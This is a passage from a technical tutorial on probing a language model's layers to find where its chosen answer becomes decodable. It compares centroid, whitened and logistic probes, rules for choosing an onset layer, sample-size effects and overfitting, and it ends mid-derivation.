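# Finding the layer at which a language model's chosen answer can be read: centroid probes, logistic probes and cross-fitting

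## What it means for an answer to emerge at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Its input passes through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, and the output of the last layer determines the prediction. The earlier layers produce long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. To find where an answer emerges, researchers fit small classifiers, called probes, to each layer's numbers and look for the first layer at which a probe can predict the model's reply.

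The result is usually a single figure, such as "layer 15 of 32". It depends partly on the model, but also on which probe the researchers fitted, how much data they had, and the rule they used to choose one layer from the accuracies across layers.

### From prompt to reply

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four open models 2,256 factual questions, including "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" Ponce was Argentine, so the correct answer is "Argentina".

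The model cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A rare name like "Aníbal" probably takes more than one. A chat model also gets a few formatting tokens around the question to mark where the user's text ends and the reply should begin. The model looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, and from then on keeps one vector at each token's position. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, according to jspace, an open toolkit for inspecting such vectors.

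Each layer then adds something to each vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the *residual stream*, and describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. If $h_0$ is the embedding and $u_k$ is what layer $k$ adds, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell .$$

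A layer has two parts that write to the stream. Its attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's, and a small feed-forward network works on each position separately. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so the vectors at neighbouring layers tend to resemble each other.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed table of weights, the *unembedding* matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores for the first token of the reply come only from the vector at the last token of the prompt, the *answer position*. A *state* is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position for one question, and the position is the answer position unless otherwise specified. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the Ponce question produces 32 states at the answer position, plus the one from before the first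 layer.

In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is normally a formatting token that is the same for every question. Its state before the first layer is therefore the same for the Ponce question as for a question about a Finnish film. Any later difference between them has to come in through attention. Earlier research on factual recall, which Rana summarises, found that this happens in a rough order. Information about the relation (here, citizenship) moves to the last position, then information about the subject, and attention heads there extract the fact itself.

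### Probes and layer curves

To build a probe for layer 15, a researcher runs the model on many questions, stores the layer-15 state for each, and labels each state with the answer the model gave. The probe is a classifier trained to predict the label from the state. Most work on this subject uses linear probes, such as the centroid probe, which picks the answer whose average state is nearest, and the logistic probe, which learns a set of weights for each answer. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were not used to fit it. The share of these questions for which it correctly predicts the model's answer is the *decodability* of the answer at layer 15. Repeating this with a new probe at every layer gives the *layer curve*, which plots decodability against depth.

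Fitting a linear classifier at every layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which studied image recognition. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, and made sure the probes did not affect it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error on new images fell from 94% after the first block to 31% after the sixteenth, rising only once, by one percentage point.

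Alain and Bengio found it odd that probes do better at later layers, since each layer of an image network computes its output from the layer before and so can't contain more information about the picture. They proposed that the network gradually rearranges the information it already has into a form that a linear classifier can use. Even random rearrangement can help. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% over the layers.

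In a language model, the argument holds for all the positions taken together but not for the answer position alone, because attention brings in information from other positions. A layer curve can therefore climb in the same way whether the answer has just arrived from elsewhere in the prompt or has been in the state for several layers in a form the probe couldn't read.

Being able to read the answer at a layer also doesn't show that the model uses it, because the probe is a classifier outside the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how a large model goes off track on ambiguous prompts, treats a high probe score as evidence only that information is present, and alters the model's states to test whether that information drives the behaviour.

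To interpret a layer curve, we compare it with the *chance level*, the expected accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing. With four equally common answers, this is 25%. In Rana's questions, it is about 4% where the answer is one of 24 countries and 10% where it is one of ten sports. When some answers are more common than others, a classifier can score higher than this without using the model's state. If a model answers "France" to 60% of the questions, a classifier that always guesses France scores 60%. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore plots each of its layer curves against a majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label.

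### The chosen answer and the correct answer

Suppose the model wrongly answers "Chile" to the Ponce question. The researcher can then label the state with either the *chosen answer*, "Chile", or the *correct answer*, "Argentina". Alain and Bengio trained their probes on the correct category of each image. Rana labels states by the chosen answer, so this state would count as an example of Chile.

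The chosen answer is the right label for studying when a model's answer emerges. If a model is about to answer "Chile", a probe that reads "Chile" from its states has read them correctly, whether or not Chile is the correct answer. A curve for the correct answer depends on both how legible the state is and how often the model is right. It is useful for other questions, such as whether a model holds knowledge that its replies don't show.

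The *logit lens* reads a middle layer without a trained probe. It applies the model's own output step, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, directly to that layer's state, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a score for every token. This works to the extent that middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is plausible for a network that keeps adding to a single running sum, but not guaranteed. In early layers the readings are often gibberish. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* attributes this to changes in representation from layer to layer, and corrects for them with a separate matrix for each layer, estimated from a thousand prompts.

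Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, applied the logit lens to multiple-choice questions with four options. At each layer they ranked the four option labels by score and recorded the rank of the label the model would finally pick. On 100 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level science test, the eventual pick of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average rank of 2.22 just before layer 25, not much better than the 2.5 expected from random ordering. At layer 25 its average rank was 1.05. Over the same step, the share of questions with the correct option ranked first rose from 24% to 40%, and it ended at 41%. The model's choice was therefore easy to read at layer 25 but usually wrong, so someone who tracked only the correct option could mistake the model's errors for difficulty in reading its state.

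### Rules for the onset layer

A layer curve has a value at every layer, and nothing in it is labelled "emergence". To report an *onset layer*, researchers need a rule. Here is an invented curve for a five-layer model that answers four-option questions, with chance at 25%:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | 30% | 34% | 40% | 72% | 90% |

Five rules that researchers use, or close variants of them, give these results:

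| Rule | Working | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above a fixed threshold, here 35% | 40% is the first value above 35% | 3 |
| Half the rise from chance to peak | 25 + (90 − 25) / 2 = 57.5% | 4 |
| Largest single jump | 40% to 72%, a rise of 32 points | 4 |
| 90% of the gain over the first layer | 30 + 0.9 × (90 − 30) = 84% | 5 |
| Peak | highest value, 90% | 5 |

The model is the same in every row, and so are the probe and the data.

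A fixed threshold is the simplest of these rules and the most arbitrary. The toy model's answer would emerge at layer 2 with a threshold of 31% and at layer 4 with a threshold of 45%. Published thresholds vary widely. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), on how models add numbers, counts a piece of information as formed at a layer only when a probe scores at or near 100% on unseen problems, which no layer of the toy model does. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) sets the onset at 60%. Probes for all six of its moral categories passed that threshold at layer 0, so the rule did not distinguish between them.

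Rana's rule sets the threshold halfway between chance and peak decodability, so it adjusts to the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, decodability is 32% at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, and it later peaks at 94%. The halfway point is around 50%, which puts the onset at layer 15. A fixed threshold of 30% would have put it at layer 14 or earlier. The drawback of Rana's rule is that anything that raises the peak, such as a better probe, also raises the threshold that earlier layers must reach.

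Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal look for the layer with the largest jump, measured as the improvement in the rank of the model's eventual pick from one layer to the next. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, use a similar rule for concepts such as toxicity. They define a "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score rises most in a single step. This works well when the curve has one sharp rise, but even a curve that climbs steadily has a largest jump. If the toy values were 30, 45, 61, 76 and 90%, the rule would pick layer 3 because its step is 16 points and the others are 14 or 15. If layer 2 were at 47% instead of 45%, the rule would pick layer 2. A layer found this way is only worth reporting along with the size of the jump.

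The peak marks the layer where a probe reads best, rather than the first layer where it can read at all. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) explicitly uses the peak in this sense, and finds that speech sounds are most decodable at layer 11 of 48. The peak has two weaknesses as a measure of onset. First, the top of a curve is often flat, so tiny differences decide which layer is the peak. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the peak for Llama-3.1-8B is at block 14 on one set of questions and block 28 on a synthetic set, where several late blocks reached a perfect score and the choice among them was arbitrary. Second, the highest of many noisy values is likely to be too high, because a layer is more likely to be selected when noise raises its score.

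Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) raise that second objection in *One Mistake, Three Layers*. They studied a protein-folding network, not a language model, but their main result concerns layer curves in general. They examined the precaution of accepting an onset only after the curve has stayed above the threshold for several layers in a row. To set the threshold, they shuffled the labels, refitted the probe many times, and took a level that shuffled data exceed about 5% of the time. Then they tested the rule on artificial data with 65 stages and a weak signal that started at stage 20.

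When the noise at each stage was independent, a rule requiring three consecutive stages above the threshold placed the onset two stages late, which is a fairly harmless error. The same rule placed it at stage 1, nineteen stages too early, when noise carried over from one stage to the next, as one would expect in a network whose layers all add to one stream. Noise that pushed one stage above the threshold also pushed its neighbours above it, so three consecutive crossings were hardly better evidence than one.

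Requiring five in a row recovered stage 20 exactly. But five was tuned to that simulation, and in a 16-layer language model a run of five would take up almost a third of the network. Even with this rule, the interval around the weak signal's onset was still 22 stages wide when Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled the data. They recommend treating an onset with an interval that wide as unresolved.

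## How centroid and logistic probes read the same state

Centroid and logistic probes both score each answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the state plus a constant, and both predict the answer with the highest score. The centroid probe's weights come from averaging states, while the logistic probe's come from a search for weights that predict the training labels well. Because every onset rule starts from a layer curve, and the curve depends on the probe, this difference alone can move the onset to another layer.

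### Nearest centroid as a weighted sum

Let $h$ be a state at some layer. The centroid of answer $a$ is the average of the $n_a$ training states at that layer for which the model chose $a$:

$$c_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i:\,y_i=a}h_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is the chosen answer to question $i$. Picking the nearest centroid doesn't look like a weighted sum, but it turns into one when we expand the squared distance:

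$$\|h-c_a\|^2=\|h\|^2-2\,c_a\cdot h+\|c_a\|^2 .$$

The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on which centroid is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 leaves a score to maximise:

$$s_a(h)=c_a\cdot h-\tfrac12\|c_a\|^2 .$$

The weights for an answer are the numbers in its centroid. Between two answers A and B, the probe picks A when

$$(c_A-c_B)\cdot(h-m)>0,\qquad m=\tfrac12(c_A+c_B).$$

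Geometrically, the probe projects the state onto the line through the two centroids and checks on which side of the midpoint it lands.

Nothing in this rule depends on how widely the states scatter around their centroids, and ignoring the scatter can be costly. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give a formula for the cost. Suppose the states for two equally common answers form two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds. Their means differ by a vector $\delta$, and they share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. A linear probe with weights $w$ and its boundary at the midpoint then has

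$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\delta}{2\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The numerator measures how far apart the weights place the two means, and the denominator how much noise the weights let through.

### An onset that depends on the probe

An invented model has two layers and two dimensions. At both layers, the mean states for the two answers differ by (2, 2). At layer 1, the noise has variance 1 in the first dimension and 100 in the second. At layer 2, both variances are 1.

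With plenty of data, the centroid probe's weights are proportional to (1, 1) at both layers. At layer 1 the formula gives $4/(2\sqrt{101})\approx0.20$, and $\Phi(0.20)$ is an accuracy of about 58%, barely above chance. The best possible weights divide each difference in means by the noise variance. This gives (1, 0.01) up to scale, which almost removes the noisy dimension and raises the formula's value to about 1.0, or 84% accuracy. At layer 2 the noise is even, so (1, 1) is also the best choice, and both probes get $4/(2\sqrt2)\approx1.41$, or 92%.

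| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variances | 1 and 100 | 1 and 1 |
| Unwhitened centroid probe | 58% | 92% |
| Best linear probe | 84% | 92% |

A threshold of 75% puts the onset at layer 2 for the centroid probe and at layer 1 for the best linear probe. The half-rise rule doesn't remove this disagreement, since its threshold is 71% for both. The means are as far apart at layer 1 as at layer 2, and the centroid curve jumps 34 points only because some unrelated noise goes away. A researcher with only that curve might wrongly conclude that the answer first became readable at layer 2.

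### Whitening

Real residual streams have this problem. Rana notes that a few dimensions take much larger values than the rest and would determine every distance if left uncorrected. If 4,095 dimensions have variance 1 and one has variance 10,000, that one accounts for 71% of the expected squared distance between a state and its centroid. The problem comes from large variation rather than large values, since a dimension that equals 500 for every question cancels out when we subtract the centroid from the state.

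Whitening fixes this by changing the units. It rotates the states onto uncorrelated directions and divides each direction by its standard deviation, so that all of them have variance 1. Measuring ordinary distance after whitening amounts to measuring

$$(h-c_a)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-c_a)$$

in the original coordinates, a quantity known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. We can expand it as before. The term that contains only $h$ drops out again, and the score is

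$$s_a(h)=c_a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h-\tfrac12\,c_a^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}c_a .$$

A whitened centroid probe is still linear, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}c_a$ in place of $c_a$. In the two-layer example, it scores 84% at layer 1, which is the highest score any linear probe can reach there.

Two natural choices for $\Sigma$ are the *within-class* covariance $\Sigma_W$, which measures how states scatter around the centroid of their own answer, and the *total* covariance $\Sigma_T$, which measures how they scatter around the average of all states and so also includes the distances between centroids. Whitening by $\Sigma_W$ gives linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, except that LDA also adds the logarithm of each answer's frequency to its score. Lee and Wang note in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* that LDA has the lowest error rate of any classifier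 for Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance.

With two answers, the choice between the two covariances doesn't matter. If a share $p$ of the states belongs to answer A, and $\delta=c_A-c_B$, then

$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma_W+p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^{\top},$$

and a standard identity for inverting such a sum (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives

$$\Sigma_T^{-1}\delta=\frac{\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}{1+p(1-p)\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta}.$$

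The denominator is positive, so the two weight vectors point in the same direction. The midpoint is also the same, so the two probes make identical predictions.

With three or more answers, centroid probes that use within-class whitening and total whitening can disagree. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in each of two dimensions, and three equally common answers have centroids at (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). The centroids have a variance of 6 in the first dimension and 2 in the second, so the total variances are 7 and 3. Consider a state at (2, 1.8). Under within-class whitening, its squared distance is 4.24 to (3, 0) and 5.44 to (0, 3), so the probe picks (3, 0). Under total whitening, the squared distances are 1.22 and 1.05, so the probe picks (0, 3). Total whitening shrinks a direction more when the centroids are more spread out along it, so the directions that best separate the answers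 count for less than they would in LDA.

Rana whitens by the total covariance, and the task has up to 24 candidate answers per question, so the probe is similar to LDA but not identical. It also keeps only the 128 directions in which the training states vary most. Some cut of this kind is unavoidable. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while Rana's questions supply at most about 3,400 training states per layer. With fewer states than dimensions, the training data show no variation in some directions, and whitening those directions would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero. However, an answer may first appear as a small shift in a direction where states vary little, and the probe will miss it if that direction is not among the 128.

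### The logistic probe

A logistic probe has a weight vector $w_a$ and a constant $b_a$ for each of $K$ answers, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_a(h)=\frac{\exp(w_a\cdot h+b_a)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k\cdot h+b_k)} .$$

Fitting the probe means finding the weights and constants that minimise

$$L=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(h_i)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{a}\|w_a\|^2 .$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the probe assigns high probability to the answers the model chose. The second is the L2, or ridge, penalty, which grows with the size of the weights. The researcher sets its strength with $\lambda$. No formula gives the minimum directly, so software searches for it, typically by starting with all weights at zero and adjusting them step by step to reduce the sum of the two terms.

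The slope of the loss shows how this probe relates to centroids. For the weights of answer $a$ it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\mathbf 1[y_i=a]-p_a(h_i)\bigr)h_i+\lambda w_a ,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y_i=a]$ is 1 if the model chose $a$ on question $i$ and 0 otherwise. Each state contributes in proportion to the probe's error on it. When all weights and constants are zero, every answer has probability $1/K$. If the answers are also equally common, the slope reduces to

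$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_a}=-\frac1K\,(c_a-\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of all training states. A first step downhill therefore moves $w_a$ along $c_a-\bar h$, and it moves the difference $w_A-w_B$ along $c_A-c_B$. That is exactly the direction the unwhitened centroid probe uses. The logistic probe starts there, and departs from it only as further steps correct particular errors.

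A heavy penalty stops it from going far. If $\lambda$ is large, the weights stay so small that all the probabilities remain near $1/K$, and setting the slope to zero gives

$$w_a\approx\frac{c_a-\bar h}{K\lambda}.$$

With two equally common answers, the heavily penalised logistic probe makes the same predictions as the centroid probe. With more answers, the two probes still separate each pair along the same direction, but their constants differ. The centroid probe subtracts $\tfrac12\|c_a-\bar h\|^2$ from each answer's score, which most affects answers whose centroids are far from the overall average. The logistic probe doesn't subtract this term, so it picks those answers somewhat too often.

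A strong penalty causes a worse problem when some answers are more common than others. The penalty usually applies to the weights but not to the constants, so as $\lambda$ grows, the weights go to zero and the constants settle at the logarithms of the answer frequencies. The probe then always predicts the most common answer, just as the majority baseline does. This fits a result in *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) that the best penalty for two Gaussian clouds of unequal size is finite.

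At the other extreme, suppose there is no penalty and an unlimited number of questions. If the clouds are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the log odds between two answers are exactly linear in the state, with weights $\Sigma_W^{-1}(c_A-c_B)$. These are the LDA weights, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds their direction. So under these assumptions, raising the penalty from zero to a very large value moves the logistic probe from the whitened centroid probe to the unwhitened one.

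### When the training states are separable

Probing experiments often have fewer questions than the state has dimensions. The training states are then almost always linearly separable, which means that some linear probe labels all of them correctly. Wang and Thrampoulidis show that this holds with high probability for their Gaussian clouds when the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples by more than two. It would hold even if the labels were random, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the state contains the answer.

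If the training data are separable, the logistic loss has no minimum without a penalty on the weights. Once a probe classifies every training state correctly, scaling up its weights and constants raises the probability of every correct label, so the loss keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow without limit.

The direction of the weights does converge, however. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it approaches the direction of the *maximum-margin* separator, the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training states on either side. A linear support vector machine (SVM) is designed to find the same boundary. The result extends to more than two answers. Convergence is extremely slow, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the late stage of training as mostly growth in the length of the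 weight vector, with a slow rotation towards the final direction.

An unpenalised logistic probe isn't fully specified until the researcher says when training stopped. With balanced answers, its direction starts along the difference between centroids and ends at the maximum-margin direction, and a limit on the number of steps determines where between the two it stops. Two researchers with the same states and loss could therefore get different layer curves if one trained the probe for longer.

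When the states are separable, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution as a support vector machine (SVM). This blurs the distinction drawn in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which classes SVMs and mean-difference probes as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression as "statistics-based".

### Choosing the penalty

Wang and Thrampoulidis studied how strong the penalty should be for ridge least squares, which is closely related to the logistic probe but minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. With a very large penalty, it is as accurate as an "averaging" rule, which uses the difference between the centroids when the answers are balanced. When the noise was spread fairly evenly over the dimensions, error kept falling as the penalty grew, so averaging was the best choice. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise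 that is equal in every direction, in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture*.

But in a simulation with 100 examples and 200 dimensions, where one direction had far more noise than the others, error fell and then rose as the penalty grew. With still more dimensions per example, having no penalty was sometimes best. A strong penalty pushes the weights back towards the raw difference between centroids, so the noisy direction influences the probe again. Layer 1 of the two-layer example has a noisy direction like this, and Rana's remark about a few very large dimensions suggests that such directions are common in language models.

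One sensible response is to let the data decide. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, fit a separate logistic probe at each layer and choose its penalty as follows:

1. They set aside about 20% of the examples for testing and 16% for validation, and use the remaining 64% for training.
2. They standardise each dimension, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training examples only.
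3. They fit a probe for each of several values of $\lambda$ and keep the value with the highest accuracy on the validation examples.
4. They refit on the training and validation examples together, with $\lambda$ adjusted for the larger sample, and score the result on the test examples.

Standardising is a partial form of whitening because it equalises the variances of the dimensions but leaves their correlations unchanged. With balanced answers and a heavy penalty, the logistic probe now approaches a centroid probe in standardised coordinates instead of the original ones, so a single dimension with a huge scale can no longer dominate.

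Gao and colleagues tested this on six models and six sets of yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text is sarcastic. Averaged over all layers, probes with a tuned penalty were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than probes with a fixed penalty of $\lambda=1/n$, equivalent to the default in the scikit-learn library. The tuned probes beat an unwhitened centroid probe by 7.2 points averaged over layers, but by 4.0 points at the best layer. The choice of probe therefore matters more at the weaker layers, which often determine where an onset falls.

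Tuning the penalty $\lambda$ separately at each layer can make layers harder to compare. The probe at layer 14 may be close to a centroid probe while the one at layer 15 is not, so part of the difference in their results could come from the change of probe. Reporting the chosen $\lambda$ at each layer would let readers check for this.

### How many questions a probe needs

The discussion so far assumes that the centroids are exact. In practice they are averages over a limited number of questions, and the small errors in individual dimensions add up over thousands of dimensions.

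Suppose two equally common answers have means a distance $D$ apart in $d$ dimensions, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. With $n$ training questions, each centroid is an average of $n/2$ states, so each of its coordinates has an error of variance $2\sigma^2/n$. The difference between the two centroids has an error of variance $4\sigma^2/n$ per coordinate. Over all dimensions, the squared length of the error comes to about $4d\sigma^2/n$. The estimated weights are the true difference plus this error. The error contributes nothing to separating the means on average, but it does let in noise. Putting these weights into the accuracy formula gives

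$$\text{accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{2\sigma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{4d\sigma^2}{nD^2}}}\right).$$

With 200 questions, the error in the midpoint also shifts the boundary, but only by about 0.07 noise standard deviations, which is negligible here.

With $d=4{,}096$, $\sigma=1$, $D=4$ and 200 questions, the error in the estimated difference has a length of about 9, more than twice the true distance. The probe's weights are mostly noise, but it is still 79% accurate because the noise is spread over thousands of directions while the true difference lies in one. The table also shows a pair of answers whose means are 2 apart.

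| Training questions | Means 4 apart | Means 2 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 79% | 59% |
| 2,000 | 95% | 72% |
| 20,000 | 97% | 82% |
| No limit | 98% | 84% |

A small sample lowers a probe's accuracy most where the signal is weak, which can move the measured onset to a later layer. Suppose the means are 2 apart at layer 10 and 4 apart at layer 11, where the curve peaks. With a threshold of 75%, the onset is layer 11 for a sample of 2,000 questions and layer 10 for 20,000. The half-rise rule gives the same results. The onset changes at around 3,400 questions, more than many probing studies have. If a layer curve has a low plateau before its jump, a larger sample might lift some of that plateau above the threshold.

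A logistic probe would probably not do better than a centroid probe in this example, because the noise is the same in every dimension. Wang and Thrampoulidis find that no method beats averaging in that case.

### Which probe learns faster

Bradley Efron compared logistic regression with LDA in 1975, and Lee and Wang describe his result. No classifier can avoid all errors when two clouds overlap, so Efron compared the methods' *excess* error, the amount by which a fitted classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate. For large samples, excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for both methods, where $n$ is the number of examples. Efron found that LDA's excess error was typically between one half and two thirds of logistic regression's, a ratio he defined as the relative efficiency of logistic regression. Logistic regression therefore needs roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many examples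 to do equally well.

The slope of the logistic loss suggests why. Once the probe confidently gives a state the right label, the slope is close to zero and the state has almost no further influence on the weights. In LDA, every state counts towards the averages, however far it is from the boundary. Lee and Wang found that support vector machines (SVMs), whose boundary depends only on states near it or on the wrong side, lose even more efficiency. When the lowest possible error was 4% to 10%, an SVM was two fifths to two thirds as efficient as LDA.

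Efron's result assumes Gaussian clouds with a shared covariance, the conditions under which LDA is optimal. It also requires many more examples than dimensions, which raw states at the answer position don't satisfy. The result is more relevant after a reduction like Rana's to 128 directions, though even then the clouds probably aren't exactly Gaussian.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that models each dimension separately, on small and large samples. For continuous data, their naive Bayes is LDA with all correlations set to zero, which makes it a centroid probe that divides each dimension by its within-class standard deviation. They showed that with unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate, because its error approaches the lowest that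 any linear classifier can achieve. But it may need a number of examples proportional to $d$ to approach that error, while naive Bayes can approach its own, possibly higher, error with a number proportional to $\log d$. Naive Bayes can therefore be more accurate on small samples and logistic regression on large ones. Experiments on 15 standard datasets supported this pattern.

Ng and Jordan's fast rate applies when a fixed fraction of all dimensions carries information about the label. The squared distance between the means, $D^2$ in the accuracy formula, then grows in proportion to $d$. If the means differed by half a standard deviation in each of the 4,096 dimensions, they would be 32 standard deviations apart, and 20 questions would be enough for near-perfect accuracy. In the worked example, they are only 4 apart in total, and every additional dimension adds noise without adding signal.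 This is why the centroid probe above still fell short of its limit after 2,000 questions, even though $\log d$ is only about 8.

Experiments are needed to show which case is closer to a language model, and the result may change with depth. If the chosen answer shifts the state only slightly in early layers and strongly in later ones, the early layers would look more like the worked example. The number of questions would then matter a great deal in early layers and hardly at all in later ones.

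Ng and Jordan's comparison also combines two differences between naive Bayes and logistic regression. Naive Bayes computes its weights from averages, and it ignores correlations. A centroid probe with full whitening also computes its weights from averages, but it has to estimate the correlations from the same limited data, so the $\log d$ rate doesn't automatically apply to it.

Gao and colleagues provide some evidence on how these ideas apply to real states. They refitted their tuned probes on random subsets of six sizes and compared the results with a prediction from the theory of logistic regression on Gaussian data, in which accuracy depends on the ratio of examples to dimensions. The median correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.90 across 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer. They also measured how stable the weights are by repeatedly dropping a fifth of the examples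 and refitting. Averaged over layers, the weight vectors from different runs had a typical cosine similarity of 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with the fixed one, where 1 means the same direction. The difference between centroids was more stable on average than either, as expected, because it is computed from averages.

### The mass-mean probe

Besides accuracy on new questions, some researchers want a probe to give the direction in which the model itself represents an answer, for instance so they can push a state along it. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can give the wrong direction even when it classifies well.

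"The Geometry of Truth" studied how Llama 2 models represent the truth of statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China." Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. Variation in the unrelated feature then affects any measurement along the truth direction. A logistic probe fitted to separable data converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which tilts the probe away from the truth direction to reduce this interference. The tilt helps classification, but the probe no longer points along the direction the model uses for truth.

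Their alternative, the *mass-mean* probe, takes the difference between the average state of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and that of the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^- .$$

The mass-mean probe is the unwhitened centroid probe for two classes when the data are centred and the two groups are equally large. If the unrelated feature varies independently of truth, it averages out of both means, so $\theta$ points along the truth direction. To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark replace $\theta$ with $\Sigma_W^{-1}\theta$, which turns the probe into LDA. In the larger models, mass-mean and logistic probes had about the same average accuracy across the test sets.

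In the first layer of the two-layer example, the means differ equally in both dimensions, so $\theta$ is proportional to (1, 1), but the whitened weights are proportional to (1, 0.01). Someone who took these weights for the model's own direction would wrongly conclude that the second dimension had almost nothing to do with the answer.

The argument holds only if the unrelated feature is independent of the label. If they are correlated, the difference between the centroids will contain some of that feature. For example, if the model mostly answers "Argentina" about footballers and "Chile" about poets, the difference between the two centroids includes the difference between footballers and poets, and more data won't remove it.

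A study can use different directions for different purposes. Marks and Tegmark apply the whitened difference between centroids to held-out statements from the training dataset, and the plain difference to other datasets. Rana measures decodability with whitened distances but uses the plain difference to move a state from one answer towards another.

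## Optimism, held-out questions and cross-fitting

A probe usually does very well on the questions used to fit it, even at layers whose states contain nothing about the answer. Its *optimism* is the gap between its accuracy on those questions and its accuracy on new ones. Optimism can raise the measured accuracy close to 100% at every layer, and a threshold rule then puts the onset near the bottom of the network. Centroid and logistic probes both have this problem, but for different reasons.

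### How a logistic probe fits random labels

Take $n$ training states with $d$ dimensions each, and suppose we want a linear probe to give state $i$ a particular score $t_i$. That means solving the $n$ equations

$$w\cdot h_i+b=t_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,n,$$

for $d+1$ unknowns, the $d$ weights and the constant. If the states are in *general position* (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) and $n$ is at most $d+1$, the equations are independent and have a solution for every choice of targets. We can therefore ask for +1 on every state labelled A and −1 on every state labelled B, and some probe meets the request exactly. With more answers, we solve the equations once per answer, asking for 1 on its own states and 0 on all the others. This works for random labels too.

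At a width of 4,096, any set of up to 4,097 questions is separable in this way. Larger sets can be separable too. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with two labels and $2(d+1)$ points in $d$ dimensions, exactly half of all possible labellings are separable. At this width, $2(d+1)$ is 8,194 questions. After a reduction to 128 directions, like Rana's, these two set sizes fall to 129 and 258.

A penalty on the weights limits this kind of fit, but often only partly. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) fitted logistic probes for attributes such as gender and religion to the states of six language models. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their harder condition, only 30% of the sentences mentioned the attribute and the rest had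 random labels. With 300 sentences, AUC on new sentences was between 0.67 and 0.73. On the fitting sentences, it was about 1 at every sample size they tried. Doubling the sample size shrank the gap between the two AUCs by only about 6%, or by about a fifth with a penalty 100 times stronger.

### How a centroid probe overfits

Each training state is part of the average that a centroid probe later compares it with. In high dimensions, that small contribution is enough to reveal the state's label, even though the probe doesn't optimize weights to fit the labels.

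Suppose two answers have $n$ questions each, and the states are pure noise with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. Take a training state $h$ labelled A. The probe gets it right if the margin

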